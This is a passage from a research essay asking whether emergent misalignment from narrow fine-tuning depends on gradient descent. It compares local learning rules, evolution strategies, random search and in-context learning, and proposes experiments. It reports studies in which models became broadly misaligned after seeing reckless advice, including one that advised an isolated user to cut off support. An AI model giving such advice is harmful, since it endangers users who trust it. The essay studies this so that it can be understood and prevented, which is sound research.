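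The guarantee for subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share one fixed metric. Shoji and colleagues show that a suitable metric exists for each step of each model, but not that these metrics match, so the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to local rules.

### Equal loss, different spillover

The two-topic example shows how much the effect on another topic can vary within the theorem's limits. The medical request is (3, 1, 0), the financial request is (3, 0, 1), and training raises the medical output from 0 to 1. If a rule multiplies the shared weight's step by 0.01 and leaves the others alone, the step points along (0.03, 1, 0). A step of the right length gives weights of about (0.0275, 0.917, 0), which correct the medical error completely. The financial output rises by only 3 × 0.0275, or about 0.08, compared with 0.90 under the plain delta rule.

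This step is still within 70 degrees of the gradient, so it satisfies the theorem. Other reweightings also satisfy it but give very different results for finance.

| Reweighting of the step | Weights after the correction | Angle from the gradient | Change in financial output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.30, 0.10, 0) | 0° | 0.90 |
| Shared weight's step times 0.01 | (0.03, 0.92, 0) | 70° | 0.08 |
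| Shared weight's step times 100 | (0.333, 0.001, 0) | 18° | 1.00 |
| Medical weight moves against its gradient | (0.57, −0.72, 0) | 70° | 1.72 |

All four learners end with the same medical output and the same training loss. Two of them have updates at the same angle to the gradient, but one has almost no spillover and the other has nearly twice as much as the plain delta rule. Researchers often report this angle, or its cosine, when they compare a local rule with backpropagation. It shows that a rule will learn, but not how much spillover it will cause.

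The angle does put a lower limit on how uneven the reweighting must be. The *condition number* of M is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction, and it equals 1 for plain gradient descent. Shoji and colleagues show that the smallest condition number that can produce a step at angle ψ is

(1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|).

At 70 degrees this is about 32, so any matrix that gives this step must stretch some direction at least about 32 times as much as another. The matrix that scales only the shared weight by 0.01 has a condition number of 100.

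Every rule of this kind follows its own low-cost directions. In ordinary length, the narrow weight change (0.03, 0.92, 0) is nearly three times as long as the broad one (0.30, 0.10, 0). But under the metric that slows the shared weight, the narrow change has a size of about 0.96 and the broad one 3.0. The question is therefore whether a rule that a brain could use would have low-cost directions like those of gradient descent.

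### What would slow the shared weight?

Feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule all treat the shared weight like any other weight. All three use the delta rule in the output layer. In the hidden layers, they multiply the sending unit's activity by a different signal, but a strong shared feature still produces a large change in every connection that carries it. A hundredfold reduction would need another mechanism that sets a separate learning rate for each connection.

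One candidate rule divides each connection's step by the average squared activity of its input, which is available locally at the connection. If the average covers only the medical request, it is 9 for the shared feature and 1 for the medical feature. The shared weight's relative step is then cut to one ninth, and the financial output rises by 0.5. Suppose instead that the average covers a long history in which every input contained the shared feature at strength 3, but only 9% were medical. The averages are then 9 and 0.09, so the shared weight's relative step is cut to one hundredth, and the financial output rises by 0.08.

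Such a rule would slow learning on features that are always present and allow fast learning on rare ones, so it would tend to keep the effects of training narrow. It is hypothetical, but it resembles second-order methods, which divide each step by the curvature of the loss. For a linear output with squared loss, the curvature for a weight is the average squared activity of its input. Lillicrap and colleagues report that feedback alignment has "elements of second-order learning", but they link this to networks whose weights start small, which isn't the case when training starts from a pretrained model. Their result also concerns the signals sent back to hidden units, not how fast the weights on a shared input feature change.

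Some evidence suggests that real synapses don't use the plain gradient. In *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023) argue that the way a rule measures the size of a weight change affects how weights are distributed after learning. Synaptic strengths in several brain areas follow a log-normal distribution, with many weak connections and a few very strong ones. Pogodin and colleagues argue that this doesn't fit a rule that measures changes by ordinary length.

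A simple alternative is a rule that changes each weight in proportion to its current strength. This could reduce spillover if the shared weight were weak, because the weight would then change little. But connections from a widely used feature may well be strong, in which case the rule would change them fastest and could increase spillover. So evidence that the brain reweights the gradient doesn't show that it does so in a way that reduces spillover.

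Feedback connections are another possible source. Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, study circuits in which each neuron receives one signal for computing and another for learning. Once the learning connections settle, the signal that reaches a group of neurons is a multiple of

VVᵀg,

where V holds the feedback weights and g is the true gradient signal. VVᵀ acts as a matrix learning rate, and it changes with experience because V does. If the neurons carrying a shared feature received weak feedback, they would learn slowly. The theory allows this, but doesn't give a reason to expect it.

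A learning rule can depart far from the gradient without making learning worse. *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) derives two rules for networks whose units feed back into one another. Their updates point in substantially different directions from the gradient, but learning is more robust. How closely a rule copies backpropagation therefore isn't a reliable measure of how well it learns, although better learning on the trained task is little evidence of how the rule affects unrelated ones.

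### Kernels by rule

Bordelon and Pehlevan compare the rules more systematically by deriving each one's kernel in very wide networks. When the features stay fixed during training, direct feedback alignment and the Hebbian rule have exactly the same kernel, which is the representation similarity in the last hidden layer. The lower layers change, but the signals that change them are unrelated to the true gradient signals, and the effects of these changes on the output cancel.

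Ordinary feedback alignment also has this kernel if its feedback weights are independent of the forward weights. If the two have a correlation of ρ, each layer's contribution shrinks by a factor of ρ for every step down from the top. With a correlation of 0.5, the third layer down contributes one eighth of what it does under gradient descent. Learning can still succeed without the lower layers' contributions. *How and When Random Feedback Works* (Garg and Vempala, 2021) describes earlier work showing that feedback alignment can reach zero training error in very wide networks even though the forward and feedback weights may never align.

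In these networks, a rule that uses fewer layers spreads a correction to other inputs more. An example is a very wide network with random weights and one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. For each unit of correction on the training input, Bordelon and Pehlevan's formulas give the following spillover onto a second input.

| Rule, with fixed features | Inputs 60° apart | Inputs 90° apart |
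|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Feedback alignment, correlation 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Feedback alignment with independent weights, direct feedback alignment, Hebbian | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The local rules spread the correction further because they keep only the output layer's contribution to the kernel, while gradient descent averages it with the hidden layer's, which is more selective. For inputs 60 degrees apart, the output layer's contribution is 61% of its value for identical inputs, and the hidden layer's is 33%. This counts against the idea that a rule which coordinates fewer weights must keep a lesson narrower. However, the calculation applies to random weights, and a pretrained model's layers may not follow the same pattern.

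The results change when the features can adapt. Under both kinds of feedback alignment, the rule's signals align with the true gradient signals during training, and they align more when the features change more. The lower layers then begin to contribute to the kernel. The last layer's representation also adapts to the task. In a four-layer network trained by direct feedback alignment, that layer's activity eventually varied almost entirely along a single pattern that matched the target outputs.

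In a two-layer linear network, a better initial match between feedback and forward weights leads to less of this change. Bordelon and Pehlevan derive an exact formula for how strongly the network's hidden representation reflects the task after training. When the product of the target and the network's richness setting is 2, this value rises from 1 to 2.39 for feedback alignment with independent weights, 1.72 for feedback alignment with a perfect initial match, and 2.24 for gradient descent. If the feedback starts out wrong, the features have to change more to compensate.

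Under the Hebbian rule, by contrast, the same two-layer network's hidden representation of each example grows but doesn't move towards the task, and most of the useful learning happens in the last layer. A Hebbian learner would therefore probably depend heavily on the representations it started with. Bordelon and Pehlevan give the kernels for these rules but didn't explore how well the rules perform on inputs outside the training set, so their results don't directly test the spillover.

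### Small networks trained by different rules

Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (2020), came closer to testing spillover. They trained small linear networks to link eight living things, such as an oak, a rose, a robin and a salmon, to their properties. Two numbers controlled the update rule, one for the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer and one for the amount of Hebbian learning. One setting of these numbers corresponded to gradient descent, and others corresponded to versions of predictive coding and *contrastive Hebbian learning*, which compares the network's activity with and without the correct output supplied.

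Most of the rules drove the training error to zero, but they produced different hidden representations. Strong inhibitory feedback, as in the paper's version of predictive coding, emphasised broad divisions such as animals and plants, while strong excitatory feedback emphasised fine ones such as oak and pine. When the Hebbian part was large, the representations no longer reflected the hierarchy of categories at all.

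Cao and colleagues then taught each network one new property of the oak and checked which other items received it. Under gradient descent, a network tested early in training extended the property to everything. Later, the property followed the family tree, spreading most to close relatives. Another rule combined excitatory feedback with a very small anti-Hebbian term, which weakens connections between units that are active together. This rule made close relatives such as oak and pine negatively correlated, so the new property didn't follow the family tree even at the end of training.

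This shows that the update rule can affect how a new lesson spreads, but the effect came through the representations. Cao and colleagues taught the new property by training only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output, with the rest of the network frozen. They had used the different rules earlier, to train the hidden layer. The experiment therefore partly supports both hypotheses, because the spread depended directly on the representations, which in turn depended on the rule that produced them.

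Refinetti and colleagues show that two rules can also reach the same loss with different weights. They trained four-layer networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, using either backpropagation or direct feedback alignment and starting each network from different random weights. The loss fell in much the same way under both rules. Two networks trained by backpropagation ended up with almost unrelated weights (a cosine similarity of at most 0.01), while two trained by direct feedback alignment with the same feedback matrices reached a similarity between 0.5 and 1.

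Refinetti and colleagues explain this by a two-phase process. The forward weights first align with the random feedback, which makes the updates more like the gradient. Fitting the data then reduces that alignment somewhat. Among the many low-loss solutions, the network converges to one that keeps the alignment as high as possible. The feedback matrices contain no information about the task, but they help determine which solution the network finds. This is a clear case of learners following different paths to the same loss, although they didn't test whether the solutions also differed on unrelated inputs.

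For networks that process sequences, *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared backpropagation with three approximations that a brain might use. Each leaves out parts of the gradient that a neuron couldn't compute. Training accuracy was mostly comparable, but on all three tasks the approximate rules had a larger and more variable *generalization gap* (the difference between training and test accuracy). They also tended to reach regions where the loss has higher curvature.

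Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to how far each step moves along the gradient. If an approximate step equals ρ times the gradient plus a component at right angles to it, their theorem limits the largest curvature at a stable solution to 1/(|ρ|η), where η is the learning rate. The limit for the true gradient is 1/η, so a rule with ρ = 0.25 could settle where the curvature is up to four times that limit. The theorem assumes one training example and one output, but the higher curvature appeared in all three tasks.

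The test examples come from the same task as the training examples, so the gap between training and test accuracy doesn't measure spillover to other tasks. A learner could do worse on new handwritten digits and still change its behaviour on everything else. The result shows that approximate rules reach different kinds of solution, but not whether those solutions spread the effects of narrow training further.

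The update rule may also matter less than the starting weights. In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?* (2025), Liu, Yang and Cueva compared trained networks with recordings of brain activity and found that a network's architecture and initial weights can affect its similarity to the recordings more than the update rule does. At comparable accuracy, networks trained by backpropagation and by a local approximation also behaved similarly over time. This somewhat supports the representation hypothesis, although similarity to brain recordings is only an indirect measure of how a network would generalize.

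### When gradient descent looks Hebbian

Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, show that gradient descent and Hebbian learning can produce similar-looking weight changes near the end of training. The cause is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once the weights stop changing on average, the learning signal must make the weights larger by exactly enough to offset this shrinkage. Hebbian learning also makes weights grow, so the two updates point partly in the same direction.

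In a small regression network, the average cosine similarity between the gradient step and a Hebbian step was −0.10 without weight decay and 0.59 with strong weight decay. Similarity to the Hebbian step also rose, from 0.00 to 0.50, for an update rule that couldn't learn because its signals came from an untrained random network. The resemblance therefore comes from the updates balancing the weight decay and has little to do with how the network learns the task.

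Gradient descent's updates can resemble Hebbian ones, but the reverse did not hold when Koplow and colleagues trained a network by Hebbian learning. At the end of training, its updates had no average alignment with the gradient, and the network performed poorly. Hebbian changes in a brain are therefore weak evidence against something like gradient descent there, and weak evidence that the brain would generalize from lessons differently. The resemblance is also unlikely to be informative about a short fine-tuning run, which usually stops before learning and weight decay balance.

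### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these experiments start from random or very small weights, whereas narrow training starts from a pretrained model. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the update rule mattered because it built the representations. A local rule used only to fine-tune a language model would inherit the representations that gradient descent built during pretraining, which removes one of the main ways an update rule can affect spillover. A model pretrained with another rule might group bad behaviours differently, but none of these studies trained a language model that way.

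The output-layer result applies most directly to local learning rules. Gradient descent and the local rules that Bordelon and Pehlevan study update the output layer in the same way, so any spillover caused by similar final representations should also occur under those local rules. In language models, the output-layer update mainly makes the training tokens more likely in every context, as Tomihari showed. A rule that made only this update could therefore make the wording of the bad answers more likely in other contexts without making the model more malicious there.

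Random feedback might give the lower layers of a pretrained model little useful training signal. *LoCA* (2026), which presents a method for tuning language models without repeated backward passes, compared random feedback signals with the true gradient signals in a frozen pretrained model and found an average cosine of about −0.005. Bordelon and Pehlevan's fixed-feature theory would predict this, since it gives the lower layers no consistent influence when the feedback is unrelated to the forward weights.

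If the forward weights could change, they might align with the feedback over time, as in the networks that Refinetti and colleagues trained. But a pretrained model's forward weights already contain most of what it learned. Changing them enough to match random feedback could make the model less competent, and that loss would be hard to distinguish from a change in spillover.

*LoCA* avoids the problem by fitting the feedback to the model. It runs backpropagation once on a sample of text, finds the linear map for each layer that best predicts the layer's gradient signal from the output error, and keeps the map's eight strongest components. On the sample, the fitted signals have a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.5 with the true ones (an angle of roughly 60 to 73 degrees). This agreement may get worse as training changes the model.

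This fitted feedback would make a fairer comparison with gradient descent than random feedback, because the learner has some chance of learning the narrow task through its lower layers. But the cosine doesn't determine the amount of spillover, as the two steps at 70 degrees in the two-topic example show. The restriction to eight components might increase spillover. If the fitted signals trained a layer's weights directly, every change to that layer's output would be a combination of eight directions. Low-rank LoRA has a similar limit, and Drake and Eberstadt found that the effects of training on insecure code spread furthest at the lowest rank.

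## Do learners that use no gradient spread the lesson too?

Backpropagation computes the gradient and local rules approximate it, but some learners never compute a gradient. A language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Evolution strategies try random weight changes and combine them according to how well they score. Random search tries random changes and keeps the best. If the representation hypothesis is right, these learners should also spread a narrow lesson whenever they use the same representations.

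### Bad examples in the prompt

Learning from examples in the prompt, or *in-context learning*, affects later answers only through the model's internal activity. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning a narrow lesson this way makes a model broadly misaligned. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight requests for financial advice, each followed by a reckless answer, and then asked it one of 64 test questions. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight examples, and did the same with extreme sports advice.

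To test whether reading harmful text is enough to change a model's answers, researchers also presented the same reckless answers as excerpts from documents. The examples produced more misaligned answers than the documents did, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 points for sports. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%.

Some of the 64 questions involve money or physical risk, so a misaligned answer to them might only repeat the lesson. On 35 questions that involve neither, the rate of misaligned answers was 28.6% after the financial examples and 31.4% after the sports examples, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% after the documents. In one such answer, the model advised a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support.

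No weight changed in this experiment, so the misaligned answers can't be a by-product of adjusting many weights together. This is good evidence that a narrow lesson can spread without any gradient step at the time of learning. Gradient descent still played an earlier part, because it built the model's ability to learn from examples. Some researchers explain in-context learning as a kind of optimisation that the model carries out in its activations, while others explain it as inference about a hidden concept.

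The effect depends on whether the model treats the bad answers as behaviour to continue. Liu and colleagues presented the financial answers as a log of earlier assistant responses, and 3.9% of the new answers were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same way raised the rate to 52.3%. The same request raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68.0%, but it had no effect with safe documents of matching length.

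The results with an explicit request are weaker evidence about whether narrow lessons spread, because asking the model to keep the style, attitude and decision rule of the examples is already a broad instruction. The plain examples without this request are the better comparison with narrow training.

In-context misalignment also does not appear in many models. In Grok 4.1, the financial examples produced 10.9 points more misaligned answers than the documents, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most refused to follow the reckless pattern or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened with more, as the model refused more often. Under fine-tuning, by contrast, misalignment usually grows as the model learns the training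 answers better.

A model that refuses to give reckless financial advice hasn't adopted the narrow lesson, so there is nothing to spread. The missing effect in some models therefore doesn't show that they lack a shared representation of bad behaviour. To compare the two ways of learning fairly, researchers would need a model that gives equally bad financial advice after fine-tuning and after reading the examples.

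### The same model, different patterns of spread

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context learning in the same four models. They had found that fine-tuned models misbehave less on prompts that the original model represents as further from the training data. To test whether examples in the prompt produce the same pattern, they placed eight demonstrations of evil answers before each of 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. The table shows the correlation between distance and how evil the answers were.

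| Model | After fine-tuning on insecure code | With eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | +0.429 |

After fine-tuning, misbehaviour fell with distance in all four models. With demonstrations, it rose with distance in three and showed no trend in the fourth. Both learners started from the same representations, so this seems to contradict the claim that any learner would spread a lesson in much the same way.

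But the two learners received different lessons. The demonstrations were openly evil answers to the eight questions from the original insecure-code study, so they taught the model to be evil in general and can't show how a narrow lesson spreads.

The distances may also have been measured from the wrong data. Li and colleagues appear to have measured distance from the insecure code in both cases, although the demonstrations contained no code. The demonstrations resemble ordinary conversation, so a chat prompt that is far from the code may be close to them. The positive correlation could then be the usual effect of similarity. Putting examples of insecure code in the prompt and measuring distance from them would avoid both problems.

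Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) provide more direct evidence that the two kinds of learning use a model's representations differently. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, they measured how adapting a model to a task changes its activity on each input, then split that change into its average over all the task's inputs and a remainder that varies by input.

Across 18 models and 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning, LoRA changed the models' activity in nearly the same direction for every input, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 between an input's change and the average change. When Gröger and colleagues replaced LoRA's contribution with its average, the models kept 85% of the improvement. Full fine-tuning was similarly uniform, with a cosine of 0.90. The change from in-context learning depended more on the input, and its average was almost at right angles to LoRA's.

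None of these tasks involved harmful training. The averages also cover inputs from a single task, so they don't show how far the change extends to unrelated questions. Still, a nearly constant push could easily affect unrelated answers. The push doesn't depend on LoRA's low rank. When the researchers removed the limit on rank, the constant part grew from 90% to 95% of the squared size of what the update added.

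In-context learning shows that a narrow lesson can sometimes spread through an existing representation without a weight change. But two learners that start from identical representations can still move the activity in different directions. The starting model therefore doesn't fully determine how a lesson spreads, and the claim that any learner would exploit the same representation is too strong.

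### How evolution strategies work

In-context learning differs from fine-tuning in many ways besides the absence of a gradient. Evolution strategies are a closer substitute, because they also change the weights and leave a permanently altered model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

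1. Make N noisy copies of the model. Copy n has weights θ + σεₙ, where σ sets the amount of noise and each entry of εₙ is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions and give it a reward Rₙ.
3. Subtract the average reward from each Rₙ and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a score Zₙ.
4. Change the original weights by θ ← θ + α(1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ, where α is the learning rate.

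The update adds the noise from copies that did better than average and subtracts the noise from those that did worse. It needs no backward pass through the network.

Earlier work used 10,000 or more copies per round for networks with at most a few million weights, while Qiu and colleagues used only 30. One of their tests was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 10.0% to 60.5%. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same question and follows the gradient, reached 32.5% at best.

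### A gradient on average

Evolution strategies don't compute a gradient, but they do estimate one. If σ is small, the reward of a noisy copy is about

R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ ε · ∇R(θ).

We multiply both sides by ε and average over many random draws. The first term on the right vanishes because ε averages to zero. The second becomes σ∇R(θ) because the entries of ε are independent and have variance 1. Dividing by σ leaves the gradient of the reward.

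For larger noise, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact version. Before the rewards are rescaled in step 3, the average update follows the gradient of the smoothed reward

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) over the noise,

where F is the expected reward. Evolution strategies therefore climb a blurred version of the same landscape. In the two-topic example, with the negative squared error as the reward, blurring lowers the reward by the same amount everywhere and leaves its slope unchanged. The average step is then exactly the delta rule's, with the same spillover.

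Evolution strategies add the same amount of noise to every weight, so their average step has the same metric as plain gradient descent. The shared-representations and update-rule hypotheses both predict that a narrow lesson should spread in this case, so evolution strategies are a weaker test of the update-rule hypothesis than they first appear.

In a deep network, the blurring could even increase the spread. To second order,

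F_σ(θ) ≈ F(θ) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures of F over all the weights).

The reward curves downwards near a good solution, so the second term is negative there. It is most negative where small random changes to the weights lower the reward most, so evolution strategies should favour solutions that are robust to such changes. Soligo and colleagues found that the general misaligned solution was more robust to disturbance than the narrow one. If that holds for random changes to the weights, evolution strategies would favour the general solution more strongly than gradient descent does.

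### Drift and forgetting

The average over all possible noise is the gradient, but the average over 30 copies is extremely noisy when a model has billions of weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, separate the movement of the weights into a part that resembles gradient descent and a random walk. If the reward didn't depend on the weights at all, the squared distance travelled after T rounds would average

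α²Td/N,

where d is the number of weights. In their main experiment, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. The formula gives a distance of 86.6 after 100 rounds and 173.2 after 400. The measured distances were 87.28 and 173.00, so nearly all the movement was random. GRPO had moved the same model only 1.00 and 1.84 at the corresponding points.

Evolution strategies and GRPO still learned about equally well, reaching 75.1% and 74.5% accuracy after 100 rounds of training on Countdown alone. Their weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Models with weights partway between the two solutions also performed well, so the extra movement was mostly in directions that hardly affected the trained tasks.

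The random walk could still affect unrelated answers. The first-order formula implies that pure noise is equally likely to push an answer in either direction, so the random walk could explain forgetting or incoherence, but not malicious answers.

In January 2026, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues reported such damage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples, once with evolution strategies and once with GRPO, and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting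 to how far the weights moved and how many of them changed, but their forgetting experiment covers only one model, one training task and one test of older skills.

Two later studies complicate that explanation. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 200 examples each, and found that evolution strategies caused 87 to 107 times as much drift as GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, evolution strategies raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

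They also measured how much training on one task changed the model's output probabilities on the other three. The change on the other tasks averaged 0.53 times the change on the trained task under evolution strategies, and 0.23 times under GRPO. This difference is uncertain because the evolution strategies result varied widely across three runs (a standard deviation of 0.41).

Some of this spillover was useful. Training on Countdown and mathematics with evolution strategies raised the model's accuracy in chemistry from 63.8% to 69.5% before it had trained on chemistry. Under GRPO, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 61.6%. A random walk would be unlikely to produce the same improvement in three separate runs, so evolution strategies probably spread some lessons in a consistent direction.

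Ba and colleagues found that models drifted 41 to 44 times as much under evolution strategies as under GRPO, but showed little sign of broad forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on five other tasks. They counted a question as solved if at least one of 32 answers was correct. By that measure, average performance on the other tasks rose under evolution strategies and fell under GRPO in all three models.

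They could also reset most of the weight changes to zero, starting with the smallest, with little loss on the trained task. Total drift is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour has changed.

Ba and colleagues suggest that the model in the January study forgot because it overfitted a small training set. That is plausible, but besides using more data, their experiments used a different training task and different tests of older skills. Hoy and colleagues' mixed results with 200 examples per task also suggest that the choice of test matters. Evolution strategies clearly cause more drift than GRPO, but the evidence that they cause more forgetting is mixed.

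All these tests measure skills, so a lower score shows lost competence and not emergent misalignment.

### Random search and the volume argument

In random search, a researcher draws many random weight changes and keeps the ones that fit the training data. There is no update step, so the result depends on how common each kind of solution is near the starting weights. According to the *volume argument*, if broad solutions fill more of that space than narrow ones, almost any learner that finds a solution will find a broad one. The spread would then not require gradient descent.

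In the two-topic example, suppose we draw all three weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1, and keep only the draws that give a medical output of almost exactly 1. The kept weights average (0.3, 0.1, 0), the same weights that the delta rule learns. The financial output averages 0.9 and is positive in about 98% of the kept draws. So a search that never computes a gradient produces the same average spillover as the delta rule.

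The agreement depends on how the noise is distributed across the weights. If the shared weight's variance is one ninth of the others', the kept weights average about (0.17, 0.5, 0) and the financial output averages 0.5. The delta rule gave the same result when the shared weight's step was one ninth as large. The noise in a random search therefore acts as a metric, and equal noise on every weight biases the search toward the same solutions as plain gradient descent.

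A large network that starts from random weights has an extremely small chance of reaching a good solution by guessing, so the argument is easier to test on small networks with easy tasks, such as classifying small images. Experiments on these networks can test whether a certain kind of generalization to new images needs gradient descent, but not whether training on bad medical advice strengthens a general feature for bad character, because the networks have no pretraining in which to learn such a feature.

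Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random search becomes practical after pretraining. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often this improved performance on a task. The share of random changes that helped rose with model size. They then built a method that draws thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 models and combines their answers by vote. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, it mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies with equal training compute, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting.

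These random changes mostly produced specialists. Gan and Isola tested 500 of them on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, creative writing and chemistry. Changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and performance on different tasks was less correlated in larger models. This is some evidence against the idea that broad solutions are always the most common kind near a pretrained model.

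But it provides little evidence about bad behaviour in particular. Writing stories and predicting chemical reactions may have less in common than bad medical advice and bad financial advice. The relevant figure would be the share of random changes producing bad medical advice that also produce bad financial advice, but Gan and Isola studied only useful skills.

In a smaller experiment from the same study, a network learned to continue simple curves, such as straight lines and waves, and then noise was added to its weights. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, the noisy copies produced a variety of continuations resembling those kinds. The same noise had almost no effect on a network without pretraining. What random search can find therefore depends heavily on what the network has already learned, as the representation hypothesis would predict.

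### The missing experiment

Searches have found no test of emergent misalignment under evolution strategies or a local rule, though one may exist. Such a test needs a model in which ordinary fine-tuning reliably spreads the lesson. Insecure code is a poor choice of training data, because Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only in open models too large for experiments with little compute. Bad medical advice would work better, because full fine-tuning on it made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model broadly misaligned, and evolution strategies already work at that size.

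Evolution strategies need a score for each noisy copy of the model. The experimenter could use the log-probability that the copy assigns to the bad medical answers, so both learners would have the same data and the same loss. Because the answers are fixed, the experimenter could also get a less noisy estimate by comparing the scores at θ + σε and θ − σε. Ba and colleagues found that this comparison reduced the noise on a task with fixed data, but not reliably when the model had to write new answers each time.

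Because the weights drift so far, the experiment needs an extra control. In one run, the experimenter could shuffle the scores among the noisy copies before each update, so that the weights would drift about as far but the model would learn nothing about medicine. Any misaligned answers from this run would show the effect of drift alone. Another run on good medical advice would show the effect of ordinary training. The main comparison should be between models with the same loss on the bad advice, at several points during training.

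Similar spillover under both methods would show that a lesson can spread without exact gradients. It wouldn't rule out the update-rule hypothesis, because evolution strategies follow the gradient on average.

A sharper test would change the shape of the noise. If the noise has covariance matrix C instead of being equal and independent for every weight, the average step for small noise becomes C∇F. Choosing C therefore sets the metric without changing the model, the data or the score. One group of models could receive much less noise in the weights that most affect activity along the misaligned persona direction, and another could receive much less in a random set of weights of the same size. If both groups learned the medical advice equally well but the first spread it less, the metric would be responsible for the difference.

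The noise would have to be reduced across many weight changes, because misalignment persisted despite Nadaf's much narrower gradient filter. A local rule could replace evolution strategies in the first comparison if it also reached the same loss.

The experimenter could also put the same medical examples in the original model's prompt. If the model then gave bad advice on new medical questions, the experimenter could compare its answers on other subjects with those of the fine-tuned models. Measuring distance from the medical examples in every case would show whether the lesson weakens with distance in the same way when no weights change.

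## Would a brain-like learner give a different result?

A brain differs from a fine-tuned language model in much more than its update rule. Fewer of its units are active at once, it may hold recent experience in a separate memory, it replays old experience, and it has learned from more than text. Any of these could change how far a narrow lesson spreads. So if narrow lessons spread less in people than in language models, local learning might not be the reason.

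Experiments on people, monkeys and small networks help show which differences matter. They measure things like reaching movements, the remembered locations of imaginary plants and brain responses to photographs. None of them tests whether teaching a learner bad conduct also changes its values.

### Which differences change the kernel?

A difference between brains and language models can affect the kernel's representation similarity, its signal agreement or the errors in the training examples.

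In a *sparse code*, each input activates only a small share of the units. Suppose a large layer of on-off units with random weights receives the medical and financial requests from the two-topic example, which have a cosine similarity of 0.9. If half the units are on for each request, 86% of those that respond to the medical request also respond to the financial one. The delta rule in the next layer would then carry 86% of a correction from one request to the other. If only 2% of the units are on, the overlap and the transfer both fall to 58%.

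With the weaker shared feature (cosine 0.5), the same change cuts the spillover from 0.67 to 0.17. So sparse codes reduce spillover most when the inputs were not very similar to begin with. In a deep network, sparse codes can also reduce signal agreement, because a rectified unit that outputs zero passes back no learning signal.

*Replay* mixes old experience with new. It adds training examples with errors of their own, but at first leaves both factors of the kernel unchanged. Suppose a learner using the delta rule is trained on bad medical advice while replaying correct answers on other topics. Each topic has one feature of its own and one shared with all the others. Once the learner has fitted all the examples, its output on a topic absent from training is 0.90 with no replay, 0.47 after replaying one topic, and 0.10 after replaying nine.

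Mixing ordinary chat with insecure code during training, as Dubiński and colleagues did, works much like replay in the brain, although the model still gave misaligned answers to some prompts.

According to one long-standing theory, the hippocampus stores new episodes quickly while the cortex learns slowly, partly by replaying them. Suppose a fast store supplies 80% of the medical correction, using a code that no other request shares, and the slow system supplies the other 20%. The financial output then rises by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. But if the learner later replays only the medical episode until the slow system has fully learned it, the financial output rises to 0.9. A person might therefore generalize a lesson less an hour after learning it than a month later.

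| Difference from a fine-tuned language model | Representation similarity | Signal agreement | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser code | Usually falls | Can fall in hidden layers | – |
| Replay | Same at first | Same at first | Adds training examples |
| Fast and slow memories | Low in the fast store | Depends on each system's rule | Different learning speeds act as a metric |
| Different earlier learning | Changes | Changes, through the later weights | – |
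| Local update rule | Same at first | Changes | May change the metric |

Earlier learning may matter most, since it shapes both factors before the narrow lesson begins. Comparing a person with a language model changes every row of this table at once.

### Shared elements in movement

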